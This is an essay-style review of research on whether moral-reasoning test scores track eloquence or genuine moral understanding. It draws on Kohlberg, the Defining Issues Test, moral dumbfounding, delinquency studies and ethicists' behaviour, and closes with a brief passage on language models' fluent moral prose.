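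The drop may have other causes. It is normal to think about losing one's licence before driving, so the problem prompts people to talk about punishment in a way that Heinz's does not. Kohlberg's manual gives scorers worked examples for his own dilemmas but none for this one, which could make good answers harder to match. Some people may also have been giving reasons after the fact to defend what they had already done.

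Kohlberg could reply that his interview was meant to find the best reasoning a person is capable of. On this view, the Heinz answers show competence, and the driving answers show how much of it the person used. That may well be right, but we still can't infer from a Stage 4 score on Heinz that someone thinks about their own choices at Stage 4.

To separate competence from register, a researcher could ask someone to justify the same decision to drive drunk, first to a friend at the bar and then to a judge. If the speaker gives the judge reasons that are a stage higher, they must have some command of those reasons, so their answer to the friend understated what they could do. The researcher would need to ask further questions to find out whether the speaker believes those reasons or has only learned what judges like to hear. The judge could ask about a case where the principle the speaker cited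 works against them, such as whether a friend who drove home just as drunk, but hit nobody, deserves the same sentence.

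## Can someone know what is right without being able to say why?

A drunk driver may give a judge good reasons that he doesn't believe. Conversely, some people seem to make good moral judgments without being able to say much to defend them. If such people are common, tests that score stated reasons rate many of them too low.

Narvaez and Bock think people commonly know what is right without being able to say why. They take the idea of tacit knowledge partly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who often remarked that people know more than they can say. They give the example of a world-class athlete who fails as the coach of a youth team because she can't explain how she plays. Nobody would conclude that she can't play, because her match results prove her skill. Morality has no equivalent test, so anyone who credits an inarticulate person with moral knowledge needs some other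 way to tell it from habit, luck or prejudice.

### What small children can tell apart

Turiel argued in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) that children can tell morality and convention apart from an early age because they learn about harm by seeing what happens to victims, and about conventions by hearing what people say about rules. In his view, they don't start with a single idea of what adults forbid and slowly separate morality from it.

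Judith Smetana tested nursery-school children in 1981, the youngest about two and a half. She showed them pictures of ten offences, some moral, such as hitting another child, and some conventional, such as sitting in the wrong place at story time. The children thought the moral offences were more serious and deserved more punishment. They were also more likely to say the moral offences would be wrong even if the school had no rule against them.

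To explain those answers, the children would have to say that some rules depend on the authority of whoever made them and others don't. Many adults would find that hard to express clearly. So the children seem to use a distinction they can't yet state.

The gap between what children can judge and what they can explain soon narrows. In 1980 Donna Weston and Turiel asked children from the age of five about imaginary schools with unusual rules. The children were much more willing to accept a school that let pupils take their clothes off than one that let them hit each other. One five-year-old explained that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts people and makes them unhappy. That is a good reason, though not a general account of how morality differs from convention.

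A sceptic could say the younger children have only noticed that hitting makes someone cry, or that adults sound angrier about it. Children who go by the adults' anger don't understand much about morality, but a child who thinks hitting is wrong because of the crying has picked out the feature that matters. Smetana's questions can't fully distinguish these two kinds of children, although the question about a school without rules helps, since children have to imagine that the adults don't object.

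### Three principles, and how often people could explain them

Adults also follow distinctions that they can't state. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people's judgments sometimes match principles that they are unaware of but that philosophers and lawyers know well, and that some of these patterns appear in early childhood. To show that people follow a particular principle without being able to state it, researchers need evidence that they use it as well as a record of how they explain their judgments.

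In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) collected both people's moral judgments and their justifications. They gave 332 people a series of life-and-death scenarios online and asked them to rate each harmful act or omission from forbidden (1) to obligatory (7). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in one respect. In several, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them results in the death of a man on a footbridge.

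The researchers tested whether people follow three principles: that it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, and worse to harm someone by touching them than without contact. Average ratings followed the relevant principle in all 18 pairs of scenarios, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed participants some of the pairs they had judged in line with a principle and asked them to explain why their judgments differed.

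| Principle | Example of the worse act and its comparison | Adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pulling a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar, or leaving alone a lever that would stop him falling | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact | Pushing the man off the bridge, or dropping him with a lever | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intention | Dropping the man so that his body slows the boxcar, or diverting the boxcar and dropping him as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

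The percentages are shares of the 526 explanations, not of people, because each participant could explain up to five pairs. Coders accepted any factual difference that could account for the ratings, so participants didn't need to use philosophical terms. The 32 percent is more striking because a quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy.

These results are hard to attribute to a general lack of articulateness, because the people who struggled to explain the intention principle came from the same group that explained the action principle easily. Someone can evidently be articulate about one part of their moral thinking but not another, and a vocabulary test would not show which part they could explain.

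Some participants may have had no real difference in judgment to explain. In four of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by 0.3 of a point or less on the seven-point scale, so a person could easily have rated one scenario slightly lower by chance and then had to justify the difference. Cushman and colleagues partly addressed this by allowing for the size of the differences, and participants still explained some of the three principles better than others.

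A larger web study, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), found the same thing for the intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Most participants could not adequately justify their judgments, and the judgments varied little with education. If schooling mainly affects how well people explain such judgments, a test scored from explanations will exaggerate the moral difference between more and less educated people.

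That still doesn't show that the judgments express knowledge. Participants could usually say that physical contact had made the difference, but several then rejected it as a reason. One admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. This person discovered a mistake by putting the principle into words. If more people could state the intention principle, some of them might reject it too.

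Cushman and Young (2011) give another reason for caution. They found that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect people's nonmoral representations of events. They think these representations help produce the moral judgments. People may therefore be applying ordinary ideas about causes and aims rather than a hidden moral principle. The distinctions could still matter morally, but that would need a separate argument, because consistent ratings don't establish it.

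### Julie and Mark

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed that people usually come up with reasons for a moral judgment after they have made it. He defined a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. He compared the reasoning that follows to a lawyer defending a client. Haidt allowed that one person's reasons can change another's intuitions, and that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment alone, though he thought this rare.

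If Haidt is right that people usually reason to justify moral verdicts they have already reached, Kohlberg's interviewers were mostly scoring how well people justified their verdicts. An articulate person would give a better justification, even after reaching the verdict in much the same way as everyone else.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from an unpublished study that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy carried out in 2000 with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and her brother Mark, on holiday in France, decide to make love. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, never do it again and keep it a secret that brings them closer. An experimenter played devil's advocate, telling students who mentioned inbreeding that there was no risk of pregnancy and those who mentioned emotional damage that there was none.

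Stanley et al. (2019) report that 80 percent of participants first said the act was not OK, and that by the end only 32 percent said it was OK. Many of the others fell back on saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons all along. They first asked 24 undergraduates how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. These undergraduates accepted that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83 on average), but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would follow for them or those close to them (20).

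Next they interviewed 28 students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their minds, and 15 appeared dumbfounded, choosing the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. But at the end of the interview, all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

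The experimenter also discounted some reasons that a harmless outcome doesn't refute. A person can condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely, and several students had likewise objected that Julie and Mark *could* have harmed themselves. Others thought incest was wrong whatever its results. Many students withdrew these reasons too after hearing that no harm had occurred, but their beliefs hardly changed. Gilligan's Amy similarly lost confidence when her interviewer kept repeating questions.

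In their third study, Royzman and his colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for their disapproval. They surveyed 53 students over a semester and set aside everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even without harm. Of the 14 who remained, four had disapproved of the act. After interviews with those four, only one still disapproved without being able to reconcile this with his other answers.

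Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying a judgment of the person who had committed a harmless but offensive act than when justifying a judgment of the act itself. This further suggests that the original interviewers had asked an awkward question. Some of Haidt's students may have disapproved of what the story suggested about Julie and Mark, but had trouble turning that into an objection to what the pair did.

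Dumbfounding has not disappeared entirely. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) gave the task on a computer, without a face-to-face interviewer, and still found dumbfounding in 20 percent of one sample and 16 percent of another. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply to Royzman that people may agree with a reason that played no part in their judgment. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend mentions that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, he says, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is a good reason to stay at home, but it played no part in his decision.

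In their largest study, 88 of 502 people chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." The researchers then compared two rules for excluding people who had a reason after all. Royzman's rule excluded anyone who endorsed a relevant principle, which left 84 people, 9 of whom (11 percent) were dumbfounded. The new rule excluded only those who also mentioned the principle in their own words, which left 294 people, 52 of whom (18 percent) were dumbfounded.

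Royzman's rule credits some people with reasons they weren't using. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 66 had endorsed a principle that was supposed to explain why it was wrong. But the new rule counts people as having a reason only if they can express it. Someone who disapproves because they think incest wrecks families, but can only write "it's disgusting", counts as having none. Neither rule can show how many people have reasons they can't express, although under both, most people were not dumbfounded.

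In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest why people struggle to explain what is wrong with taboo acts. People learn to class an act as wrong by repeatedly treating it as wrong, and they rarely discuss incest, so the judgment becomes automatic without any reasons attached to it. This explanation is plausible, and it makes dumbfounding poor evidence for tacit knowledge, because a person could acquire a baseless taboo in the same way and feel just as sure of it.

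### The virtuous peasant and Huckleberry Finn

Some philosophers think that a good person may have little use for principles. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch complained that moral philosophers had forgotten that "an unexamined life can be virtuous". She wanted a theory that did justice to both Socrates and the virtuous peasant. She thought that the main moral task is to pay just and loving attention to other people, and that someone who sees another person's situation clearly will often have nothing left to deliberate about.

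Iris Murdoch's main example is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks that her son has married beneath him. M finds his wife vulgar and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves beautifully towards her throughout. M reminds herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful. M has made moral progress, although her conduct has not changed.

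M is an imperfect example of inarticulate moral knowledge, because her progress consists partly in finding better words. Murdoch knew of plainer cases. She thought we meet goodness most convincingly in simple people, such as "inarticulate, unselfish mothers of large families", but she also called these cases the least illuminating. Philosophers can say a great deal about M because she can say so much to herself. Even so, an interviewer who asked M to justify a course of action would miss her progress, because she needed words to describe one particular woman.

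Nomy Arpaly chose a clearer case in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he feels guilty towards Miss Watson, who owns Jim and never did Huck any harm. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he finds he can't do it and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

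The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had read this in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit. Huck has talked with Jim on the raft and seen him hope, worry and miss his family, and has come to see him as a person like any other, though he doesn't put it to himself in these terms. That is why he can't betray Jim. Jim's humanity is also what makes betraying him wrong, so Huck acts for the right reason even though he couldn't name it. A person who merely felt squeamish about handing anyone over would deserve less praise.

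Huck would do badly in Kohlberg's interview. If asked whether he should have turned Jim in, he would say yes, because Jim was Miss Watson's property and she had treated Huck well. The scorer would record those reasons accurately but miss the understanding that kept Huck from handing Jim over.

But Huck's understanding is limited. Later he invents a steamboat accident to explain why he is late, and when a woman asks if anyone was hurt, he says no, and adds that it killed a black man. He may only be saying what she expects to hear. Still, he never concludes in the novel that slavery is wrong. He has never stated what he saw in Jim, so he has no principle to apply to people he hasn't met. Arpaly can fairly reply that her claim was about whether Huck deserves praise for what he did, and a person can deserve praise for one good act without understanding every case like it. But a test of moral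 understanding would need to cover those other cases.

### Owing other people a reason

Kohlberg and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would say that something is missing from Huck's morality even on the raft. When I say that Heinz should steal the drug, I claim that the druggist, who loses by the theft, ought to accept it too, and not only that I'd like Heinz to do it. If the druggist asks why and I can only say that it feels right, I have given him nothing to consider or dispute, and he has to put up with my feeling only because I got my way.

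Kohlberg built this demand into his highest stage. Rest and colleagues describe his idea of "moral musical chairs", in which a person imagines being each of the people involved in turn and asks which claims they could still make. The druggist could hardly insist on his price after imagining himself as the dying wife, but she could still claim the drug after imagining herself as the druggist.

Habermas thought that no one could work out what is right alone. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a real discussion, where they speak for themselves. If I imagine the position of the druggist in Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, I may get it wrong. Perhaps he has debts, or a second customer who is also dying. He has to be able to tell me, and I have to be able to answer. On this view, giving reasons and responding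 to other people's is part of moral maturity.

People who can't examine their judgments also have trouble correcting them. In Narvaez and Bock's own example of tacit processing, viewers of American local news repeatedly see pictures of black suspects and learn to think of a black man when they hear about a criminal. The association works without the viewer's intention, just as tacit moral knowledge would. A landlord might turn a tenant away because something about him felt wrong. That feeling may have come from signs of dishonesty or from the man's skin color, and the landlord can't tell which by consulting it again. If he has to give a reason, he or somebody else can check it.

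Haidt would point out that an eloquent landlord can always find a reason to reject a tenant, such as a gap in the references. This is a serious difficulty, and it shows that fluency alone doesn't protect against discrimination. The tenant needs to be able to ask whether white applicants with the same gap got the flat, and the landlord has to be willing to change his mind if they did. He doesn't have to be articulate to do this, and an articulate landlord can still evade the question.

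The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related point in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). She argued that people can be present in a discussion and still be excluded, because listeners take calm, orderly and articulate speakers more seriously. This is a problem for Habermas if the druggist has a law degree and Heinz stammers. But his theory also provides the remedy. Agreement counts only if everyone affected can take part, so the others should help Heinz say what he means.

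The requirement to justify oneself is less demanding than it sounds. The plain speaker who defended Heinz's theft against the whole town by saying, "They'd want the drug if it was them," has given the townspeople a reason they can consider and answer. Kohlberg and Habermas have good grounds to want such reasons, but their argument doesn't show that the reasons must mention rights or precedence.

Rest and his colleagues are in a more awkward position. They define postconventional thinking as an appeal to ideals that people can share. They say that justifying an act involves more than saying, "My conscience told me it was right," and that the justification must be open to criticism based on logic, evidence and new experience. Yet they praise the DIT because it lets people respond from tacit understanding, without having to argue for anything.

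They could reply that the ideal has to be open to criticism, but the person who holds it needn't be a good critic. Someone might rank the item on basic rights first without being able to defend it, and still give it up on hearing a good objection. This defense is consistent, but the DIT never presents an objection, so a person who would reconsider gets the same score as one who wouldn't. The test therefore doesn't observe the openness that, by their own definition, separates postconventional thinking from private conviction.

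### Judges, advisers and parents

Rest and his colleagues draw a distinction that helps to show when people need spoken reasons. They separate macromorality, the morality of laws, institutions and social roles, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face and includes being courteous, remembering a friend's birthday and turning up on time. They think Kohlberg's theory is more useful for macromorality. That makes sense, because laws bind strangers who wouldn't know why they should obey unless they were told the reasons.

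Judges have to give reasons so that the losing side can decide whether to appeal and later courts can tell which cases are alike. According to a well-known story, Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English chief justice, advised a new colonial governor who had to hear cases to decide as he thought just but never explain himself, because his decisions would probably be right and his reasons would certainly be wrong. The advice assumes that someone can judge well without being able to explain why. It may have suited the governor, but it left the people whose cases he heard unable to show when he had made a mistake.

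Jurors in an English or American criminal trial usually give a verdict in open court without giving reasons. But they have to argue with one another in private, so a juror with sound judgment and few words can still be outtalked. The system depends partly on the other jurors noticing when a quiet juror has seen something important.

Whether an adviser needs to give reasons depends largely on what the other person wants from them. An old friend who says, "Don't go into business with him, I can't tell you why," may be worth listening to if she has been right about people before. A member of a hospital ethics committee can't ask for the same trust. The family and the doctors don't know her record, another member may have the opposite hunch, and the family should be able to understand a decision it has to live with. She needs to say what she thinks is at stake, though she can do it in short sentences.

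Parents depend far more on good judgment. They have to notice that a child is frightened rather than naughty, or that the older one started the quarrel, and be patient at the end of a long day. A parent could do all this well and have nothing to say about the Heinz dilemma. Parents sometimes have to explain themselves, because a child who gets told off will want to know why. "Because you hurt her" is usually enough, and it points the child to what the five-year-old in Weston and Turiel's study had already noticed about hitting, that it hurts people.

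## Do people with higher scores behave better?

If moral scores reflected only eloquence, they would not predict behavior once researchers controlled for verbal ability. If two people are equally articulate and the one with the higher moral score is more likely to hand in a lost wallet, the score probably reflects something besides eloquence.

This test can mislead in either direction. A fluent teenager may talk a police officer out of an arrest and so look better behaved in official records, and a vocabulary test would miss much of that fluency. Conversely, a score that doesn't predict conduct may still measure understanding well. The treasurer of a football club may know why she shouldn't borrow from its funds and do it anyway because her rent is due. Her predecessor may never have thought about it, and left the money alone out of habit or because the bank required two signatures. *Embracing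 the Complexity of Moral Action* points out that people who can make reasoned moral judgments often fail to act on them. A weak link between scores and conduct is therefore a bigger problem for Kohlberg, who claimed that true knowledge of justice predicts virtuous action, than for Rest's group, who treated moral judgment as one of several components of morality.

### Thirty-two measures out of forty-seven

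*Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), by the psychologist Augusto Blasi, is the best-known early review of the evidence. Blasi sorted the research by type of behaviour: delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life conduct. Overall, the studies seemed to support the view that moral reasoning guides action, but he thought this support needed qualifying in each area.

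Some of the clearest results came from research on delinquency, where 10 of 15 studies found that delinquents reasoned at a lower stage than other adolescents. The evidence on honesty and altruism pointed the same way but was weaker. Blasi also found that people at higher stages were better at resisting pressure to change their opinions, but he found little evidence that postconventional people were better at resisting pressure to change their actions. Articulateness and understanding could explain this difference equally well. Someone who argues well can answer a group's objections and keep an opinion, but refusing to go along with the group may take courage.

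Other reviewers, who looked at five kinds of behaviour, called the evidence for a link remote but did not rule one out. They noted that few people in the studies reasoned at the principled level and that researchers had tested only a narrow range of behaviours.

Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour were significantly related to scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The measures covered prosocial conduct and good professional decisions. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development gives the figure as 37. If DIT scores were unrelated to behaviour, chance would produce only two or three significant results, so either figure is good evidence of some relation.

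Neither figure shows how strong the relation is, because significance depends on sample size as well as the size of the correlation. We would expect the same count in both of the invented cases below.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation between moral score and behaviour | .30 | .10 |
| People tested on each measure | 65 | 590 |
| Significant results expected out of 47 | 32 | 32 |
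| Variance in behaviour that the score explains | 9% | 1% |

A hospital choosing between applicants might learn something useful from their DIT scores in the first case, but would learn almost nothing in the second. The 15 measures without a significant result are equally hard to interpret, since a correlation of .40 is not significant in a sample of 20 people. The count also doesn't show how many of the 32 relations would remain after controlling for verbal ability.

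Rest's group thought the P score alone might understate the link between moral judgment and conduct, because people differ in how far they act on the considerations they think important. Their Utilizer score measures how well a person's ratings on the DIT fit the decision the same person recommends. Someone who rates upholding the community's laws as very important and then says that Heinz should steal the drug gets a low score. Moral judgment should predict conduct better among people with high Utilizer scores. The idea is sensible, but it gives researchers a second chance to find a link if the first analysis fails, so they should say in advance which analysis they will rely on.

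### Young offenders

In 1978, Emler, Heather and Winton gave the DIT to 34 incarcerated young men and to controls of similar logical ability. The controls had higher P scores, which a difference in logical ability could not easily explain. But the scores were not related to how much offending the participants reported. If poor moral reasoning led to crime, we would expect those with the lowest scores to have offended most.

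The study was too small to rule out a modest link with offending, since a correlation in a group of 34 has to reach about .34 to be significant. Young men in custody may also hide some of what they did, or exaggerate it.

In 2006 Geert-Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies, covering 4,814 delinquent and nondelinquent adolescents. On average, the delinquents' moral scores were .76 of a standard deviation lower. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about 22 percent of the delinquents would score above the average nondelinquent. The gap is large for this kind of research, but it was smaller when scorers did not know which adolescents were delinquents, at .78 compared with .92.

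Stams and colleagues conclude that the gap remains after controlling for intelligence. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared studies with one another and did not adjust each adolescent's moral score for IQ. The gap was .96 in studies where the delinquents had low intelligence and .50 in studies where their intelligence was average. The smaller gap is still medium-sized, but the nondelinquents in those studies may have been more intelligent than the delinquents. When they considered eight characteristics of the studies together, intelligence no longer made a significant difference of its own, though with only 50 studies the analysis could easily have missed one.

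By a rough calculation, verbal ability might account for about a third of the gap in moral scores that Stams and colleagues found between delinquents and other adolescents. Suppose that delinquents are half a standard deviation lower in verbal ability, and that verbal ability correlates .50 with moral scores within each group. Verbal ability would then account for a gap of about .25 standard deviations in moral scores (.50 × .50). To account for the full gap, the verbal difference would have to be about one and a half standard deviations, or 23 IQ points, far more than researchers usually find between the two groups.

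The calculation leaves out the parts of articulateness that a verbal test doesn't measure. A sixteen-year-old in custody may know plenty of words and still give a visiting researcher one-line answers. This could help explain why the gap was .86 on production tasks such as Kohlberg's interview and only .60 on recognition tasks such as the DIT. Blasi had noticed the same pattern. Nine of eleven studies using production tasks found lower scores among delinquents, while none of the three using recognition tasks did.

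John Gibbs and his colleagues explain the pattern differently. They suggest that some delinquents can recognise Stage 3 reasoning but can't yet come up with it themselves or apply it to a new situation. A boy whose friends suggest stealing a car has to think of his own reasons, so a test that requires this may be closer to real life than one that lists reasons for him. But the interview also requires him to explain his reasons to an adult, which he doesn't have to do when deciding whether to steal the car.

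One result counts against the idea that eloquence alone explains the scores. The gap was 1.16 in studies that included delinquents with psychopathic disorder and .72 in the others. Glibness and superficial charm are on the standard checklist for psychopathy, so a test that rewarded smooth talk should have favored these adolescents. They may not have been smooth talkers at that age, but their results are consistent with a test that measures concern for other people's claims.

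### What custody does to the comparison

Most of the studies tested delinquents in institutions, where the gap was .82, compared with .52 among delinquents who were not incarcerated. The gap was 1.34 for those held for 18 months or more and .71 for those held for six months or less. Being locked up may hold back moral development, since inmates make few decisions for themselves and spend their days with other offenders. But the adolescents with the longest sentences had probably also committed the worst offences.

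Articulateness may affect who ends up in custody. Stams and colleagues raise the possibility that courts send some adolescents to detention partly because of the moral arguments they offer for their actions. A boy who can explain why he was wrong to hit someone may go home with a warning, while a boy who understands this equally well but only shrugs may be detained. Researchers who compared inmates with schoolchildren would find lower moral scores among the inmates even if the two boys had behaved the same way. Matching the groups on IQ would remove only part of this bias.

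Offenders can also give better reasons than their scores suggest. In 1984 the psychologist Anthony Hains asked delinquents and nondelinquents to answer first as themselves and then as policemen, and both groups scored significantly higher as policemen. In 1980 Robert Petronio reported that young people who were back in court within two years of being put on probation had higher moral scores than those who were not. He suggested that repeat offenders used high moral standards to make their own behaviour look less bad. Later research found that delinquents with lower moral scores are more likely to excuse themselves by blaming the victim or playing down the harm, which complicates his explanation.

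Following offenders over time avoids the comparison between inmates and schoolchildren. *Moral development and recidivism*, a 2011 meta-analysis of 19 studies with 15,992 offenders, found that those with more mature moral development reoffended less. The correlation was .20 for moral cognition overall, .57 for production tasks and .16 for recognition tasks. The .57 probably rests on relatively few offenders, since the overall correlation is much closer to .16. Articulate people leaving prison may also find it easier to get a job or persuade a probation officer to give them another chance, which could reduce reoffending regardless of how well they understand justice.

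If better moral judgment prevents crime, programmes that teach it should reduce reoffending. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that compared young people in such programmes with control groups. The programmes raised moral judgment by .39 of a standard deviation but had almost no effect on reoffending (.03).

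The two results come mostly from different studies. Eleven measured moral judgment and eleven measured reoffending, but only two measured both, so we can't tell whether the participants whose judgment improved went on to commit fewer crimes. We therefore can't conclude that the young people had only learned to talk better. An earlier study, published by Leonard Leeman, Gibbs and Dick Fuller in 1993, is another reason for caution. It found that a programme had no immediate effect on moral judgment, yet participants whose moral judgment had improved were less likely to reoffend in the year after their release. Even a real gain in understanding might not stop someone from reoffending if they go back to the same friends and addiction and have no job.

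### Do ethics professors return their library books?

Philosophers were among the highest scorers on the DIT, and few people are more articulate about morality than those who teach it, so their conduct is an interesting test of whether skill with moral reasons leads people to behave better. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have compared ethics professors with philosophers in other specialities and, in some cases, with professors in other fields.

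The comparison with other philosophers is the most useful one here. Specialists in metaphysics are presumably about as good with words as specialists in ethics, but they spend much less time arguing about right and wrong. Comparing the two groups therefore holds verbal ability roughly constant without a vocabulary test.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, review 18 measures of this kind. For one, they sent professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates and counted the replies. Several others come from a survey.

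| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Had gone more than 30 days without contact with their mother | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Had registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Had recently given blood, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
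| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

At philosophy conferences, audiences at ethics sessions were no less likely than those at other sessions to talk during the talks or leave cups behind. About three-quarters of the speakers at both kinds of session had paid their registration fee. Of the philosophy books off the shelf at university libraries, 8.5 percent of obscure ethics books were missing or over a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of other books, though students may have been responsible for some of these.

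Ethicists behaved worse on only one of the 18 measures, and 15 showed no significant difference. The other two were about charity, and their results conflict. Ethicists reported giving much more than other philosophers. But when the researchers promised to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey, the reply rate rose from 59 to 67 percent among other philosophers and stayed at 59 percent among ethicists. The ethicists may have preferred to choose when to give, or some may have overstated what they gave. The survey also checked for honesty, and 56 percent of each group gave at least one suspicious answer.

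In about 18,000 observations pooled from 17 of the measures, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8 percent of cases and other philosophers in 21.1 percent. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them, so any general difference in this sort of behaviour is probably small.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey in which ethicists held stricter opinions than other professors. Sixty percent of ethicists thought it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But ethicists' behavior was not systematically more consistent with their stated opinions than their colleagues' behavior was.

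In a replication, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and reached much the same conclusion. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes them as finding that ethicists had stronger moral attitudes but "did not differ in their moral behavior or attitude-behavior consistency". The one exception was that the ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian. Perhaps arguments change diet more readily than other habits, but with so many comparisons, one difference could also have arisen by chance.

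Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, think that such results challenge the view that explicit reasoning has much power over what people do. The results do count against a simple form of that view, in which more practice at moral argument steadily improves conduct. They are weaker evidence about the DIT, because the professors didn't take it and philosophers of every speciality would probably score near the top. If moral understanding improves conduct mainly by getting people from Stage 2 to Stage 3, we shouldn't expect a difference between two groups who passed that point in their teens. It is also possible that people who worry about their own conduct are drawn to ethics, and would behave worse if they had never studied it.

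Rest's group could object that calling one's mother and clearing up after a lecture belong to micromorality, while the DIT is about laws and institutions. The objection seems fair for most of the list. But voting is among the clearest cases of macromorality. Official records show that ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all voted about 1.1 times a year. Specialists in political philosophy voted no more often than the rest.

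Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they chose behaviour they could conveniently count. They did not measure how gently ethicists speak to their children or whether they would stand up to a dictator. Colleagues might be better judges of an ethicist's overall behaviour. When philosophers were asked about particular people in their own departments, 44 percent rated the ethicist's moral behaviour above that of a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology, and 30 percent rated it below. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and some respondents may have assumed that an ethicist would behave better.

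### Measuring all three in the same people

The most direct way to test the confound is to measure moral scores, verbal ability and conduct in the same people, then calculate the correlation between score and conduct with verbal ability held constant. Emler, Heather and Winton came close in 1978, but they matched the groups on logical rather than verbal ability. Their study is weak evidence for either side because it was small and the result depended on whether they defined bad conduct by a prison sentence or by what the men reported.

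The 1999 review by Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry is stronger evidence because it covers over 20 studies, but the summary by Rest and colleagues doesn't report how much of the link with behaviour remains after controlling for verbal ability. A drop in the correlation from .30 to .25 would support the DIT, but a drop to .08 would leave it with little practical use, even though it could still be statistically significant in a large sample.

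If the true partial correlation were about .18, a new study would need around 240 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Researchers would also need to observe conduct themselves, since articulate people may be better at describing their own behaviour favourably. One option is a social dilemma, a game in which each player can either contribute to a shared pot or keep the money and benefit from what the others put in. Players should choose privately and without discussion, so that nobody can do well by talking the others into contributing. Miranda-Rodríguez and colleagues used a social dilemma in 2023 to study whether moral reasoning predicts cooperation. Adding a vocabulary test to such a study would take only a few minutes. A recorded conversation would take longer to score, but it would pick up some of the fluency that a vocabulary test misses.

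## What do the scores of language models show?

A vocabulary test can help separate eloquence from understanding in people, but it would be of little use with large language models, which are programs that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Nearly all current models have enormous vocabularies and write fluently on almost any subject, so there is little variation in verbal ability to control for.

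The way developers train language models makes the confound worse. They first train a model on a vast collection of human writing, which includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns, philosophy textbooks and almost certainly many discussions of Heinz. The model can then finish the sentence "Heinz should steal the drug because" much as a philosopher would. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. People will probably prefer an answer about Heinz that mentions dignity and considers the druggist's side, so this training pushes the model towards prose that scorers place at the highest stages.

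A schoolgirl also learns from other people's arguments and from praise, but she has learned about unfairness in other ways, such as being left out of a game or seeing a friend cry. A researcher can also watch how she treats her classmates, whereas most of what a language model does is write.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this difficulty the "facsimile problem", a term from a paper by Haas and colleagues. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. It will defend Heinz on Kantian grounds and then condemn him on the grounds of strict property rights, and it isn't obvious which answer a researcher should score.

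### The Defining Issues Test in 2023

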